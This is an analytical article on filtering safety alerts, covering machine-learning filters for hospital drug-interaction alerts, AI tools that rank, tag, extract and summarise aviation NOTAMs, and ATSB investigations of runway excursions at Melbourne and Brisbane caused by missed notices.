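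Among 9,887 patients, staff gave 26.2 high-risk drug combinations per 1,000 drug administrations with the new alerts and 35.6 without them. After adjusting for differences between units and patients, the researchers estimated a 12% reduction (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%). Staff also monitored patients better when they gave a high-risk combination, and patients spent less time in intensive care, according to Medical Xpress's *Study shows a computerized decision support system reduces high-risk drug combinations* (2024).

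The principal investigator described the lesson as fewer and more relevant alerts. That fits five of the nine units. The other four had no interaction alerts before the trial, so their doctors went from none to some. The 12% combines the effects of removing low-risk alerts and introducing high-risk ones, and the second could account for a good part of it. The main outcome counted prescriptions rather than injuries, and only for combinations on the high-risk list, so it would not have picked up harm from a pair that the panel had wrongly classed as low-risk. Even so, the trial is much stronger evidence than an override rate, because doctors could not improve the result without changing what they prescribed.

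Hospitals can remove false alarms without losing critical alerts. In a doctoral thesis, van der Sijs tested six ordering systems with the same set of made-up prescriptions, only some of which should have triggered an alert. The best system raised 79% of the alerts it should have and correctly raised no alert in 84% of the other cases. The worst scored 38% and 11%. The ranking was the same on both measures because the better systems used more details of the prescription and the patient. All six systems also missed some hazards. Four could not properly check drugs that patients take less than once a day, such as methotrexate, which can do serious damage if a patient takes a weekly dose every day.

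### Filters that learn

Switching off a type of alert removes it for every patient, even though the same drug pair may be dangerous for one and harmless for another. Machine learning could in principle decide which alerts to show for each patient. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten hospital studies of this idea, found in a search up to May 2023. The reductions in alerts ranged from 14% to 90%. Hospitals had put only two of the systems into practice, and no team had tested its model on data from outside the institutions where it was developed.

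The headline reductions hide large differences in what the models were trying to do. Four of the studies report enough for a comparison:

| | What the model looked for | Effect on alerts | Share of targets it caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segal (2019), Israel | Prescription errors | From 371 to 4 per 1,000 prescriptions | Not reported |
| Corny (2020), France | Prescription errors | Fewer false alerts | 74% |
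| Liu (2022), US | Alerts that users would respond to | 14% to 54% fewer, depending on the model | At least 99%, by design |
| Lee (2022), South Korea | Prescription errors | From 1,613 to 158 a month | 81% |

The Korean system, which doctors used for children's outpatient prescriptions, cut alerts by 90% but missed about one error in five. Whether that is acceptable depends on which errors it missed. Corny's team examined this for their own model, which caught 74% of the prescriptions that needed a pharmacist's intervention. None of the errors it missed was life-threatening. The hospital's existing software caught 69%.

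MedAware is an alert system in use at Sheba Medical Center in Israel. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* credits it with nearly 100 times fewer alerts than the old rule-based software and over eight times as many prescribing changes. The figures in Graafsma and colleagues' review show that the second claim is true only per alert. Doctors changed their prescribing after 43% of MedAware's alerts and 5.3% of the old system's. Per 1,000 prescriptions, that is about 2 changes with MedAware and about 20 with the old system. If the reported shares of relevant alerts hold for all alerts, MedAware produced about 3 relevant alerts per 1,000 prescriptions and the old system about 59.

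MedAware was built to run alongside ordinary alerts and look for other kinds of error, and 60% of its alerts came from monitoring patients after the doctor had prescribed. In a test at two Boston hospitals, the existing software would not have generated 68% of MedAware's alerts, so adding MedAware finds hazards that would otherwise go unmentioned. But a hospital that switched off the old alerts because the new ones were much more precise would lose most of the relevant alerts it had before. Some of those may have been relevant but unimportant, and the reported figures don't show how many.

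Graafsma and colleagues list counts of alerts, judgements of relevance, changes to orders and statistical scores as outcomes for the ten studies, but not harm to patients.

### What a model learns from overrides

Liu's team had by far the largest dataset of the ten, with nearly 3.5 million alerts. It could be that large because the model learned to predict how users would respond to each alert, which the log already recorded, so nobody had to read any charts. The best version hid 54% of the alerts while keeping at least 99% of those that had succeeded with users. The published figures imply that about 9% of alerts had succeeded before filtering, so filtering roughly doubled the share of successful alerts among those shown, to 19%.

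A model trained on overrides learns which alerts clinicians ignore. If tired clinicians ignore some critical alerts, the model learns to hide those too. Testing won't reveal the problem because the test uses the same labels. An ignored critical alert counts as noise, so hiding it improves the model's score. The 99% is recall for alerts that users responded to, which may be very different from recall for alerts they should have responded to.

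The Seoul data can be used to estimate the size of this difference. Suppose a model correctly predicted doctors' responses to all 382 alerts, and the hospital hid every alert that doctors were expected to override. The table shows the results for a model that learned from the log and for one that learned from the responses as corrected by the chart review.

| | Alerts shown | Appropriate alerts shown | Recall | Precision |
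|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 382 | 28 | 100% | 7.3% |
| Perfect prediction of the log | 182 | 14 | 50% | 7.7% |
| Perfect prediction of the corrected responses | 27 | 13 | 46% | 48% |

The model trained on the log would score 100% on its own test but do no better than a coin toss at picking out appropriate alerts. Appropriate alerts were almost equally common among those the log listed as overridden and those it listed as accepted, so the label was almost useless for deciding which alerts to show. Correcting the labels makes the filter far more precise, and a doctor would probably be glad to have it. It would still hide 15 of the 28 appropriate alerts, because doctors failed to follow those 15. These numbers come from a small sample that over-represents poor alerts, so they illustrate the problem but shouldn't be used to predict results in a real hospital.

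Hiding those 15 alerts might make no difference to the same doctors on the same day, since they didn't follow them anyway, but a filter applies one pattern to everyone, including people who respond to alerts differently. In Yoo and colleagues' data, trainee doctors received 90% of the alerts and overrode 64% of them, while senior doctors overrode 56%. A model trained on that log would mostly learn the trainees' habits and then apply them to senior doctors. In the New York clinics, nurse practitioners were about four times as likely as doctors to accept a drug alert, though both rates were below 1%. A filter trained mainly on doctors' clicks could hide alerts that the nurse practitioners would have used.

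Hiding the alerts also removes the chance that doctors would start to heed them. The argument for cutting alerts is that people will pay more attention to those that remain. If that is right, doctors might have heeded some of the 15 alerts with fewer others on the screen, but no one would find out from a filter trained on their responses to the crowded screen. Once the software stops showing an alert, no one can accept or override it, so the next round of training has no new evidence that the first was wrong.

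Hospitals can use better labels, but these take more work to collect. Corny's team judged their model by whether a prescription needed a pharmacist to step in, which is closer to what matters than a doctor's click. Balestra and colleagues, in another of the ten studies, also predicted which orders would need intervention. Their model caught 99% of them, but only 9% of the orders it flagged needed it. Hospitals could also use an expert panel, as in the Dutch trial, or review charts for a random sample of overrides. None of these methods will produce 3.5 million labels, but a few thousand good ones would at least let a hospital check which alerts a model trained on the easier labels is hiding.

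Masud and colleagues checked patients' own histories for evidence of whether allergy alerts were needed. Their hospital's software raised 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023, an average of 11 for each patient who had any, and clinicians overrode 98.9% of them. Fewer than one in ten alerts involved the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest were for related drugs. In 70% of cases the patient had received the drug before, and in 52% they had received it after the allergy was recorded. Masud and colleagues concluded that the hospital could potentially suppress between 52% and 70% of the alerts safely, assuming these patients tolerate the drug.

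This label is more informative than a click, because a patient who took the drug either reacted or didn't. But Masud and colleagues counted doses without checking the notes to confirm that each patient had tolerated the drug. They acknowledge that some reactions come late or never reach the record, and that drugs such as vancomycin can cause a reaction in someone who tolerated them before. Earlier overrides also affect the label. A patient often receives a drug after the allergy is on record because a clinician dismissed an alert, and if that clinician was dismissing every alert, the dose shows only that nobody stopped it. Masud and colleagues raise this possibility, noting that clinicians at the hospital override 81% of all interruptive alerts.

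Language models might help here, since they can read the notes and look for signs of a reaction after each dose. Masud and colleagues propose this, but as of January 2026 they knew of no study in which a language model had used a patient's own data to decide which alerts to suppress. Researchers have tried the models on related tasks. *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support* is about improving the rules behind alerts. Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) worked across 16 medical specialties in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*.

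*Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events* reports that GPT-4 missed several clinically significant interactions in simulated cases, and recommends that a clinician review every alert before anyone changes a prescription. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is much less capable than newer models, so its misses are a poor guide to theirs. A hospital could measure a newer model's recall before relying on it by running it on past alerts and having pharmacists read the patient charts for a sample of the alerts it would have hidden.

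## How AI tools sort, rank and rewrite notices

There are published recall figures for at least one NOTAM filter, which EUROCONTROL built for its own staff and which ranks notices without hiding any. Tools for pilots and dispatchers often go further and demote notices, hide them or replace them with new text, but their makers publish much less about what the tools miss.

### Scoring by relevance

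EUROCONTROL's operations centre manages the flow of air traffic across Europe. Uylenbroeck, who worked on the tool, reports in *NOTAMation* (2021) that staff there receive 500 to 900 NOTAMs on a weekday and have to read them all. Only about 1.5% of these, or roughly 8 to 14 a day, matter to them, because those require a change to EUROCONTROL's own data. They arrive at unpredictable times while staff are doing other work.

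The tool gives each notice a score from A, for those most likely to need a data change, down to F. Marcozzi (2024), in *From AI to Sky*, a thesis based on a traineeship at EUROCONTROL, describes five steps:

1. Software splits the notice into its fields. This sometimes fails on badly formatted notices, mostly from before 2014.
2. If staff have entered a keyword and the notice contains it, the notice counts as certain to be relevant.
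3. The software checks the notice against combinations of coded fields, mainly from the Q line, that never led to a data change in eight years of records. A match gets a relevance of zero.
4. It does the same with common word sequences. One is "ACT MUST BE COORDINATED", which marks an airspace activation that staff usually learn about from other tools.
5. A small neural network estimates the relevance of everything that remains.

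The network has three layers of ten artificial neurons. Because 98.5% of notices needed no data change, the network could at first score well by predicting that none did, so the developers gave more weight to the rare notices that did. For a notice that replaces or cancels an earlier one, a particularly useful clue was whether the earlier notice had led to a change.

The first three columns below are Uylenbroeck's results. The last follows from them and the 1.5% base rate.

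| Scores read | Notices a day | Recall | Approximate precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 to 14 | 83% | 80% to 90% |
| A and B | 17 to 31 | 92% | 40% |
| A, B and C | 45 to 82 | 96% | 16% |

These are good results. On a busy day, someone who read 31 notices instead of 900 would see 92% of the relevant ones. The 83% for A alone is slightly below Marcozzi's 85% standard for accepting the model. If staff stopped reading after C, they would miss about one relevant notice every two or three weekdays, and only about one in 1,500 of the unread notices would be relevant.

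Steps 3 and 4 carry a risk because they treat a combination of codes that has never led to a data change as one that never will. Suppose a combination needs a change 1.5% of the time, the average rate for all notices. After 30 such notices, there is a 64% chance that none has needed a change. It takes about 200 notices for that chance to fall to 5%. Neither Uylenbroeck nor Marcozzi gives a minimum number of notices for a combination to count as irrelevant.

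The network is also weak on new or very rare kinds of event, because it has had little or nothing to learn from. Uylenbroeck's examples include a volcanic eruption and the closure of a whole country's airspace. The keywords are meant to cover these cases. According to EUROCONTROL's *NOTAM prioritization with AI*, the tool will put any alert about a potential crisis at the top of the list. But somebody has to know which keyword to enter, and the first notice of a crisis may arrive before anyone knows.

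The model learned from past staff decisions, so it has a milder version of the problem with hospital filters that learn from overrides. A data change is better evidence than a click on "dismiss" because somebody had to do the work, but the records still count any relevant notice that staff overlooked as irrelevant.

For now, a low score only delays a notice. Staff still go through the whole list because they must not miss a relevant notice, but they can leave the low scores for a quiet part of the day. The danger at this stage is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. Uylenbroeck expects staff to have trouble recognising a relevant notice labelled E or F because they will so rarely see one. She suggests that letters reduce the bias because they are simpler than probabilities, though it isn't obvious why people would question an F more readily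 than a 0.3%.

### Tagging and demoting

It is harder to train a model on relevance for pilots than for EUROCONTROL's staff, because the staff all need the same thing from a notice and pilots' needs vary. OPSGROUP, an association of airlines, pilots and dispatchers, tried to use a bot called Norm, which ICAO helped to build, to rate how critical each notice was. OPSGROUP expected Norm to need at least 10,000 notices rated by pilots and dispatchers before it was usable.

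OPSGROUP's *The Finish Line* (2023) describes a different scheme that separates a notice's subject from its importance. A group of 50 pilots, dispatchers and NOTAM experts drew up 50 tags in nine categories, such as runways, airspace and hazards. A language model gives each notice the matching tag, and each airline decides which tags are critical. The briefing opens with the critical notices, moves routine ones, such as changes to parking stands or taxiways, to a supplement, and omits irrelevant ones. An airline can also exclude notices about birds, grass cutting and failed obstacle lights.

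A tag for runway closures would have moved the closure notice from page 8 to the front of the Air Canada crew's briefing for San Francisco.

The scheme can lose a notice if the model tags it wrongly. It can also lose a correctly tagged notice, because the airline chooses its critical tags in advance, and a taxiway change that is routine for most flights may matter to a particular one. A crew in a hurry may never open the supplement. OPSGROUP set a target of cutting the volume at least tenfold but set no target for missed notices.

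Rey Orozco, Viso Dominguez and colleagues (2025), in *A Semi-supervised Approach to Multi-label Classification of NOTAMs using BERT*, tested how well a model could apply a simpler set of 11 tags, based partly on OPSGROUP's 50. They tagged 8,497 notices by hand, kept 1,700 for testing and used almost 99,000 untagged notices as extra training data. A notice could have several tags, so one about a closed runway would get both "runway" and "closure".

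The model got the full set of tags right on 87.5% of the test notices. Its recall was 99% for "runway" and 94% for "closure". If an airline put only notices with both tags on the front page, 6 or 7 in every 100 runway closures would end up in the supplement, assuming the model did as well on them as on runways and closures in general. BERT is a small language model from 2018, and a current one would probably do better. An airline would still need to measure recall for each tag it cares about, because the 96% average over all tags doesn't show that recall was lower for closures.

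Some designs hide notices rather than add a supplement. Abdulrahman (2024), in *A Framework for Filtering Irrelevant NOTAMs*, trained a model to sort notices into "keep" and "remove" and reported 76% accuracy. Accuracy gives equal weight to leaving an irrelevant notice in the briefing and removing a runway closure from it.

Software can hide notices without using AI. Jeppesen's *Global filtering to exclude irrelevant NOTAMs affiliated with specific Q-codes* (2026) introduces a tool that removes notices according to their codes. Such rules are predictable, and an airline can list exactly which codes it excludes, but issuers sometimes choose the wrong code. In one of IATA's examples, a notice about an unusable approach was filed under the catch-all code QXXXX, so an airline that had excluded that code as clutter would have missed it.

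### Turning notices into fields

A more ambitious approach extracts the facts from each notice and stores them as a record, with separate fields for details such as the airport and runway. Software can then compare the record with a flight plan. A Chinese research team published two studies of this approach in November 2025.

For *NOTAM-Evolve*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) collected 10,000 notices from worldwide traffic in 2024. Two dispatchers independently filled in the fields for each notice, and a more senior expert settled their disagreements. The dispatchers recorded what a notice meant even when it did not state this explicitly. For example, if a notice gave the reduced length of a runway's approach lights as 300 metres, they recorded that the runway had only a basic approach lighting system.

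The system the team built has three parts.

NOTAM-Evolve begins by looking up airport data. One notice closes Choiseul Bay airport to all operations but doesn't mention a runway, so a simple program might record the airport as closed and the runway as open. NOTAM-Evolve's language model writes a query to a database of how things in aviation are related, which returns the airport's runway. The system uses that answer to search tables of current airport data and gives the results to the model along with the notice. The model can then record the runway as closed too. If the tables are out of date or the search returns the wrong rows, the model may not record the right runway as closed.

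The training uses the model's own errors. Liu and colleagues started with a small open model, had it process the training notices and compared its answers with the dispatchers'. They first trained it further on the notices it had got right. Then they paired right answers with wrong ones for the same notice and trained the model to prefer the right ones. They repeated the whole cycle three times, with more and more practice on the difficult notices. The weight of a notice *x* in the practice set was

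*w*(*x*) = (1 − *α*)/*N* + *α* · exp(*βξ*(*x*)) / Σ exp(*βξ*).

Here *N* is the number of training examples, *ξ*(*x*) is the share of the model's recent answers to notice *x* that were wrong, and *β* sets how strongly errors count. *α* rises to 1 over the rounds, so practice is spread more evenly at first and later concentrates on the notices with the most errors. The formula has no term for how much an error matters to a pilot, so a wrong flight category and a wrong runway get the same extra practice.

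In the last part, the system paraphrases the notice in five ways, keeping the abbreviations, times and safety-critical numbers, then extracts a record from each version and chooses the most common answer. Voting this way raised the average score from 72.1% to 76.2%. If errors in the five versions were independent, a majority would be right about 86% of the time, so the versions must often share errors. Voting helps when the model is inconsistent, but it can't correct an exception that the model misreads the same way in every version.

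Liu and colleagues marked a record as correct only if every field and the format matched the dispatchers' version exactly. The table compares their system with the model they started from and with DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that had the same airport data but no special training.

| Type of notice | Starting model | NOTAM-Evolve | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lights | 41.0% | 62.0% | 72.5% |
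| Areas | 48.4% | 72.5% | 87.1% |
| Runways | 44.6% | 83.6% | 79.2% |
| Taxiways | 49.2% | 86.8% | 92.4% |
| Average | 45.8% | 76.2% | 82.8% |

The gain of 30.4 percentage points over the starting model is large, but the larger model was better on everything except runways. Liu and colleagues argue that a small model is still useful because airlines often can't send their data to an outside company. The models in the table are almost two years old, and today's would probably score higher.

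The other study, *Knots* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025), tested five models, without retraining them, on 12,347 notices annotated by dispatchers. It used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and applied it to individual fields rather than whole notices. The best set-up, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with five worked examples, scored 96.3% on landing aids, 84.2% on runways and taxiways, and 77.4% on airspace. Notices about landing aids are short and fairly standard, while those about runways and airspace were around four times as long and required the model to follow more rules.

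The team tried voting here too, this time over answers generated repeatedly from the same text, with some randomness. Voting made the results slightly worse, so the benefit in NOTAM-Evolve may come from the paraphrasing.

### Correct fields and missed notices

A record can match the dispatchers' version exactly and still omit something a pilot needs, because the record has no field for it. The fields in NOTAM-Evolve's published instructions for runway notices are the airport, the runway, the aircraft types and kinds of flight affected, and whether the notice applies to takeoffs, landings or both. The example record for a runway closure at Denver contains neither the hours nor the word "closed". A notice like the Dubai one is badly misleading without its schedule. Other software could take the hours from a notice's coded items, but the score doesn't measure whether it does.

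The same instructions make the model treat a partial closure as a full one, which is cautious but creates false alarms and hides how much of the runway is still usable. The model is also told to ignore taxiways, aprons and lighting, so a notice that covers a runway and its lights has to go through two sets of instructions. If the software uses only one set, the output leaves out either the runway or the lights but can still be scored as fully correct.

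*Knots* addresses part of this problem. Its authors warn that automated systems often overlook details that are rare but critical, such as a mention of snow or a restriction on certain aircraft. They asked an expert to go through 500 notices and mark any useful information that the standard fields didn't cover, then tested several ways of finding it with a small language model:

| Method | Recall | Precision |
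|---|---|---|
| One pass by the model | 83% | 89% |
| Three passes with different roles | 96% | 84% |
| Three passes, then a debate to merge and challenge the results | 93% | 92% |

Liu and colleagues prefer the last version because it has the best balance of precision and recall. That is reasonable for their purpose of designing better fields in advance. It could be a bad choice for a live safety filter, since the debate removed some useful details to get rid of clutter.

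Average accuracy is also a poor measure of how well a system handles critical notices when they are rare. Suppose a system processes 10,000 notices, of which 100 are critical, and gets 76.2% of the total right. It would have the same average if it got every critical notice wrong and 77.0% of the others right, or every critical notice right and 76.0% of the others.

The errors can also be harmless. A record with the wrong flight category counts as a failure in NOTAM-Evolve, but if the software still puts the runway closure at the top of the briefing, the pilot sees it. So the 83.6% for runways doesn't mean pilots would miss 16.4% of runway closures. They could miss more or fewer.

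EUROCONTROL could calculate recall because its records show which notices its staff acted on. To calculate it for pilots, someone would have to match notices to particular flights and judge which notices should have changed what the crew did. More notices of the same kind wouldn't help, because the two datasets contain no flights.

### New text in place of the original

Pilots are most likely to notice rewriting tools, since these change what is on the screen. On 14 July 2026, ForeFlight (2026), which makes a widely used flight-planning app, announced a feature called ClearNOTAMs. It shows a plain-English summary of every NOTAM as the main text, and pilots can tap to see the original beside it.

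Ryan (2026), in *ForeFlight Adds AI Summaries For NOTAMs*, explains that ForeFlight uses several AI models for different types of notice and runs automated checks on each summary before displaying it. If a summary fails the checks, or the system hasn't finished processing a new notice, the app shows only the original. This is sensible because a detected failure still leaves the pilot with the coded text.

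However, the checks may not catch the error. A summary can read well and correctly say that a runway is closed on weekdays, but omit the hours. If it passes the checks, a pilot has no reason to tap through to the original unless they suspect that something is missing. Pilots can turn summaries off or put the original first, but the summary comes first by default.

A pilot who spots an error can report it from the app. The app then shows that pilot the original notice instead of the summary and sends the report to ForeFlight's review team. Other pilots presumably keep seeing the summary until the team acts.

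ForeFlight added ranking and hiding tools at the same time. Pilots can filter notices by category, issuer and activation time, pin some to the top and collapse others to a single line. Collapsing is safer than filtering because the line remains as a reminder. But a pilot may collapse a notice after reading a faulty summary, and both steps can lose information.

A good summary would make a notice like the one at Portland much easier to read, though it wouldn't have helped the Southwest crew, who never had that notice in view.

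The Weather Company offers a similar product, Smart NOTAMs, to dispatchers first. A screenshot on its page *Smart aviation NOTAMs cut through the noise and streamline flight operations* shows 647 notices to review. The software groups notices by subject, highlights those it ranks as important, summarises them in plain language and links to the originals.

Ravi Vanmali, who heads The Weather Company's aviation team, described the safeguards in AviationPros' *The Weather Company Debuts Smart NOTAMs to Save Time in the Cockpit* (2025). The company logs every request, traces each summary to its source notices and monitors measures "like relevance and conciseness". It also flags content that the model may have made up. None of these safeguards is aimed at omissions. A summary with no invented content can still leave out a condition, and doing so makes it more concise.

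Neither company gives a miss rate in these accounts. ForeFlight reports only impressions from early testing, in which pilots felt less daunted, spent significantly less time on NOTAMs and felt more confident that they understood them. The time saved is a real benefit if it holds up, but pilots would also feel more confident after reading a clear summary that left something out. The Weather Company names some of its metrics but gives no results, and Vanmali says the product helps ensure that "no critical detail is missed". Of the developers discussed here, only EUROCONTROL's, whose users still read every notice, have published how many relevant notices their filter ranks too low.

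IFALPA, the pilots' federation, thinks AI has great potential for NOTAMs but complains that the improvements made by airlines and data providers are inconsistent. It wants a new industry standard for presenting notices. Without one, the same runway closure can appear at the top of one briefing, in the supplement of another and behind a summary in a third.

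## Relevance: how a careful filter can drop the notice that matters

Any tool that ranks, tags or hides notices needs a way to decide which ones matter. Most of the tools described so far judge a notice only by its code, subject or wording. But whether a notice is critical depends on who is reading it and when, so the tools should also consider the operator's plan and knowledge.

To put this more exactly, let *a*(*p*, *k*) be the right action for an operator with plan *p* and knowledge *k*. A notice *n* is critical for that operator if

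*a*(*p*, *k* + *n*) ≠ *a*(*p*, *k*),

meaning that the right action with the notice differs from the right action without it. The same text can go from clutter to critical if the plan changes, if the reader knows less, or if the reader has a different decision to make. In two Australian runway incidents, dispatchers and pilots had the same notice about the same runway, but it mattered only to the pilots' decision.

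Neither incident involved AI. Dispatchers highlighted points for the crews, and pilots decided which notices to read closely. Rule-based software also selected notices by code for the Brisbane flights, but it kept the important one.

### Two questions about one runway

In September 2023, Melbourne Airport was carrying out night works where its two runways cross. From 22:35 each night, the works closed the northern end of runway 34, leaving 2,089 of its usual 3,657 metres for take-off. *Runway excursions on take-off* (2025), the final report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), covers two airliners that ran past the temporary end.

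A Malaysia Airlines A330 left for Kuala Lumpur at about 23:45 on 7 September with 247 people aboard. A Bamboo Airways 787 left for Hanoi shortly before 23:00 on 18 September with 212 people aboard. Both lifted off in the safety zone between the end of the shortened runway and the works, then crossed the edge of the worksite about 7 and 4.5 metres up, respectively. People were working there both times. The jet blast hit lights and marker cones, and one worker reported a stress-related injury, but nobody was physically hurt.

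The Malaysia Airlines and Bamboo dispatchers both knew about the shortened runway and, allowing for it, calculated that their planes could take off at their planned weights. Since the notice imposed no weight limit, they left it in the ordinary list of NOTAMs and didn't draw their crews' attention to it. The Bamboo dispatcher also sent the crew an email that mentioned several other points and indicated that there were no special NOTAMs for the flight.

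The crews instead had to choose a runway entry from a menu in the tablet program that works out takeoff thrust, flap setting and speeds. When a runway is longer than a plane needs, pilots usually take off with reduced thrust, which limits engine wear but uses more of the runway. For runway 34, both airlines' programs had one entry for the full length and another for the shortened runway. The pilots didn't have to type in a length, so they needed the notice only to know which entry to choose. Both crews chose the full length.

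| | Malaysia Airlines, full length (used) | Malaysia Airlines, shortened | Bamboo, full length (used) | Bamboo, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thrust | Reduced | Full | Reduced | Full |
| Flap setting | 2 | 3 | 5 | 20 |
| Decision speed | 159 knots | 136 knots | 165 knots | 144 knots |
| Distance to accelerate and stop | 3,463 m | 2,047 m | 3,500 m | 2,205 m |

The decision speed is the highest speed at which pilots can safely begin to abandon a take-off. The last row shows the distance a plane needs to reach that speed and then stop. The shortened runway and its stopway offered 2,239 metres, so with the right settings both planes would have had room to stop, the 787 with only 34 metres to spare. The worksite began about 2,540 metres from the start of the runway. On these figures, a crew that abandoned the take-off at the decision speed it had actually calculated could have ended up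 more than 900 metres inside the works.

The pilots in each crew made their calculations separately and then compared them. The results agreed because the pilots had all chosen the same wrong entry.

The dispatchers had to decide whether the flight could leave at its planned weight. The answer was yes with or without the notice, so by the definition above the notice wasn't critical for their decision. It was critical for the crews, because it changed the menu entry they should have chosen. The dispatchers weren't careless in their calculations, but their answer held only if the crew used the settings for the shortened runway. That depended on the crew spotting the notice, which the dispatchers had decided not to highlight.

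In ATSB's *Flight crews unaware of shortened runway before taking off over Melbourne Airport* (2025), chief commissioner Angus Mitchell said both airlines expected their dispatchers to highlight all safety-critical information, but neither made sure they did. Malaysia Airlines told investigators that its dispatchers did not routinely put this kind of information in the special notes. A crew would therefore have been wrong to take the absence of a note as reassurance.

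A cruder filter could have done better. If the airlines had put every change in runway length on the front page, whether or not it limited the plane's weight, both crews would have had the notice in front of them.

### Why it happened again 11 days later

The Malaysia Airlines captain noticed during the take-off that the runway end lights looked "very close", but was concerned about rejecting the take-off and did not want to startle the first officer by adding thrust. The pilots discussed the lights briefly after reaching 10,000 feet. They had heard nothing from air traffic control and the plane was behaving normally, so they flew on to Kuala Lumpur. Two of the three Bamboo pilots also thought the lights looked too close. None of them realised at the time that they had missed a notice.

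People on the ground reported the problem. One person at the worksite said their vehicle "shook violently" as the A330 went over. A works safety officer filed a report, which the airport reviewed the next day. After the Bamboo take-off, runway workers again alerted the airport. If the site had been empty on either night, the error might have come to light later or not at all.

The airport stopped the works on 8 September, reviewed the risks and resumed them on 11 September. It sent all airlines a safety alert explaining that a crew had selected the wrong runway length, and it updated its other publications about the works. These warnings still had to get through each airline's filters to reach the pilots.

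On 12 September, Malaysia Airlines told its dispatchers to start copying the notice about the shortened runway into the special notes, which appear on the front page of the flight plan.

Bamboo acknowledged the alert on 13 September but decided not to update its own notice to pilots. That notice, which Bamboo had reissued on 8 September, and the performance program already contained the correct runway data. The notice included four pages of temporary runway data for 14 airports. Its front page had a special note about works at Sydney but nothing similar about Melbourne. Bamboo had established that its pilots could select the right runway, but not that they would know they needed to, which was much the same mistake the dispatchers had made.

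The Bamboo crew was also under pressure. The plane lost electrical power three times, which delayed preparations by about 40 minutes, and the pilots skipped their usual second look at the notices. When a controller asked whether they had the latest airport information, they said yes without having listened to it. After this second incident, the airport cancelled the remaining works that required a shortened runway, according to ATSB's *Preliminary report into Melbourne take-offs past temporary runway end*.

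### How often crews missed the notice

The dispatchers' decisions can't be the whole explanation, because both crews had the notice in a fairly short list. It was fifth of 10 runway notices in the Malaysia Airlines package and sixth of 19 airport notices in Bamboo's. It described the reduced length with few abbreviations, and one of the Malaysia Airlines pilots later said it was clearly written. Both crews had also listened to a recorded airport broadcast that mentioned the change, but wrote down only the runway in use and the weather.

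The ATSB concluded that the crews had a reasonable opportunity to find the notice. It pointed out that up to 30 departing crews a night had apparently used the right runway length. Many were Australians who probably flew to Melbourne often, but many others would have been foreign crews who knew the airport no better than these two crews did.

The investigators' dates allow a rough estimate of the miss rate. The airport shortened the runway at night from 23 January to 3 March, with a break after the first incident, and again from 15 to 26 May and from 6 to 18 September. If work went ahead every night, the runway was shortened for 61 full nights. It was also shortened on 18 September, but the airport stopped work that night after the first departure, the Bamboo flight. At 30 departures a night, about 1,830 flights left on the shortened runway, and two of them overran, or about 1 in 900.

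In September alone, the rate was about 1 in 135, based on about 270 flights. This somewhat exaggerates the risk, because the only reason to single out September is that both incidents happened then. But crews may have been more likely to miss the notice by then. Malaysia Airlines had sent its pilots a memo about the shortened runway in February, seven months earlier, and hadn't issued a company notice to remind them.

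The figure of 1 in 900 counts only crews that overran, so more crews may have missed the notice. Some could have flown a plane that needed less runway, or learned about the works from a controller who chose to mention them. Others may have taken off in the opposite direction, where the route to the runway passed close to the works. The estimate is also very uncertain because it is based on only two incidents. If overruns happened independently, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1 in 7,500 to 1 in 250.

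At 30 departures a night, a rate of 1 in 900 means one overrun a month. That rate is for the whole system of notices, dispatchers, broadcasts and pilots, so it doesn't show how much highlighting the notice would have helped. To estimate that, researchers would need to know which of the other crews' dispatchers highlighted it.

Even highlighting the notice wouldn't have guaranteed a safe take-off. At Prague in 2012, the crew of an A319 noted a similar notice in their briefing package but later forgot it and calculated their take-off for the full runway length.

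### One strip of asphalt, two names

A runway has a different name in each direction. One runway at Brisbane is 01R for planes heading north and 19L for planes heading south. On 30 November 2022, works closed 871 metres at its southern end. Planes landing on 01R had to touch down farther along because the airport had moved the threshold, the start of the part available for landing. Planes taking off on 19L were heading towards the works and had 2,689 metres available instead of 3,560.

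ATSB's *Runway excursion involving Boeing 737-8FE, VH-YFH* (2024) explains how a Virgin Australia captain dismissed a runway notice before a flight from Melbourne to Brisbane. The notice gave the distances for both directions, but its headline was "RWY 01R THR DISPLACED". The dispatcher's note read "YBBN RWY 01R DISPLACED BY 921M. NO LDW PERF LIMITATION." YBBN is Brisbane and LDW is landing weight, so the dispatcher meant that the change didn't limit the plane's landing weight. The captain expected to use 19L, the same runway in the opposite direction, and took the note to mean that the works didn't affect performance calculations for 19L.

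The package contained about 120 notices over 18 pages, and the captain used the headlines to judge which ones were relevant. This notice's headline matched the dispatcher's note and didn't mention 19L, so the captain set it aside. The reduced distances for 19L were farther down in the notice, above a remark from the airline's engineers giving the runway entry that crews had to select in the performance program. Eight notices in the package had remarks like this, but in six of them the engineers wrote only that the notice had no effect on performance.

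ATSB's *Distraction, misinterpretation contributed to 737 entering closed runway section during take-off roll* (2024) warned pilots against dismissing notices based on the headline alone. The advice is sensible, but the airline's turnaround schedule allowed only about five minutes to plan the next flight, which would give a pilot who spent all of it reading 120 notices about two and a half seconds for each.

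The crew landed on 19L and turned off about 850 metres before the closed section. They saw no works, which strengthened the captain's belief that the runway was normal. For the return flight, the dispatcher wrote a note to draw the crew's attention to the notice, but the note also named only 01R. The captain had already judged the notice irrelevant, so the pilots assumed they had dealt with it and didn't reconsider it.

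The captain copied the correct length, 2,689 metres, from the airport broadcast onto the take-off card, then selected the normal runway in the performance program. The first officer used the card for a second calculation but didn't notice the handwritten figure.

The captain also chose to start the take-off from an intersection partway along the runway, where the works left only 1,910 metres. The dispatcher had found no weight limit for the flight, which was correct for a take-off from the start of the runway, but the plane was too heavy to take off from the intersection even at full thrust. If the pilots had selected the shortened runway, the program wouldn't have offered them the intersection.

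The plane lifted off in the closed section and passed over a line of cones, blowing three of them out of place. A tower controller saw it happen, and air traffic control told the crew about the cones as the plane climbed.

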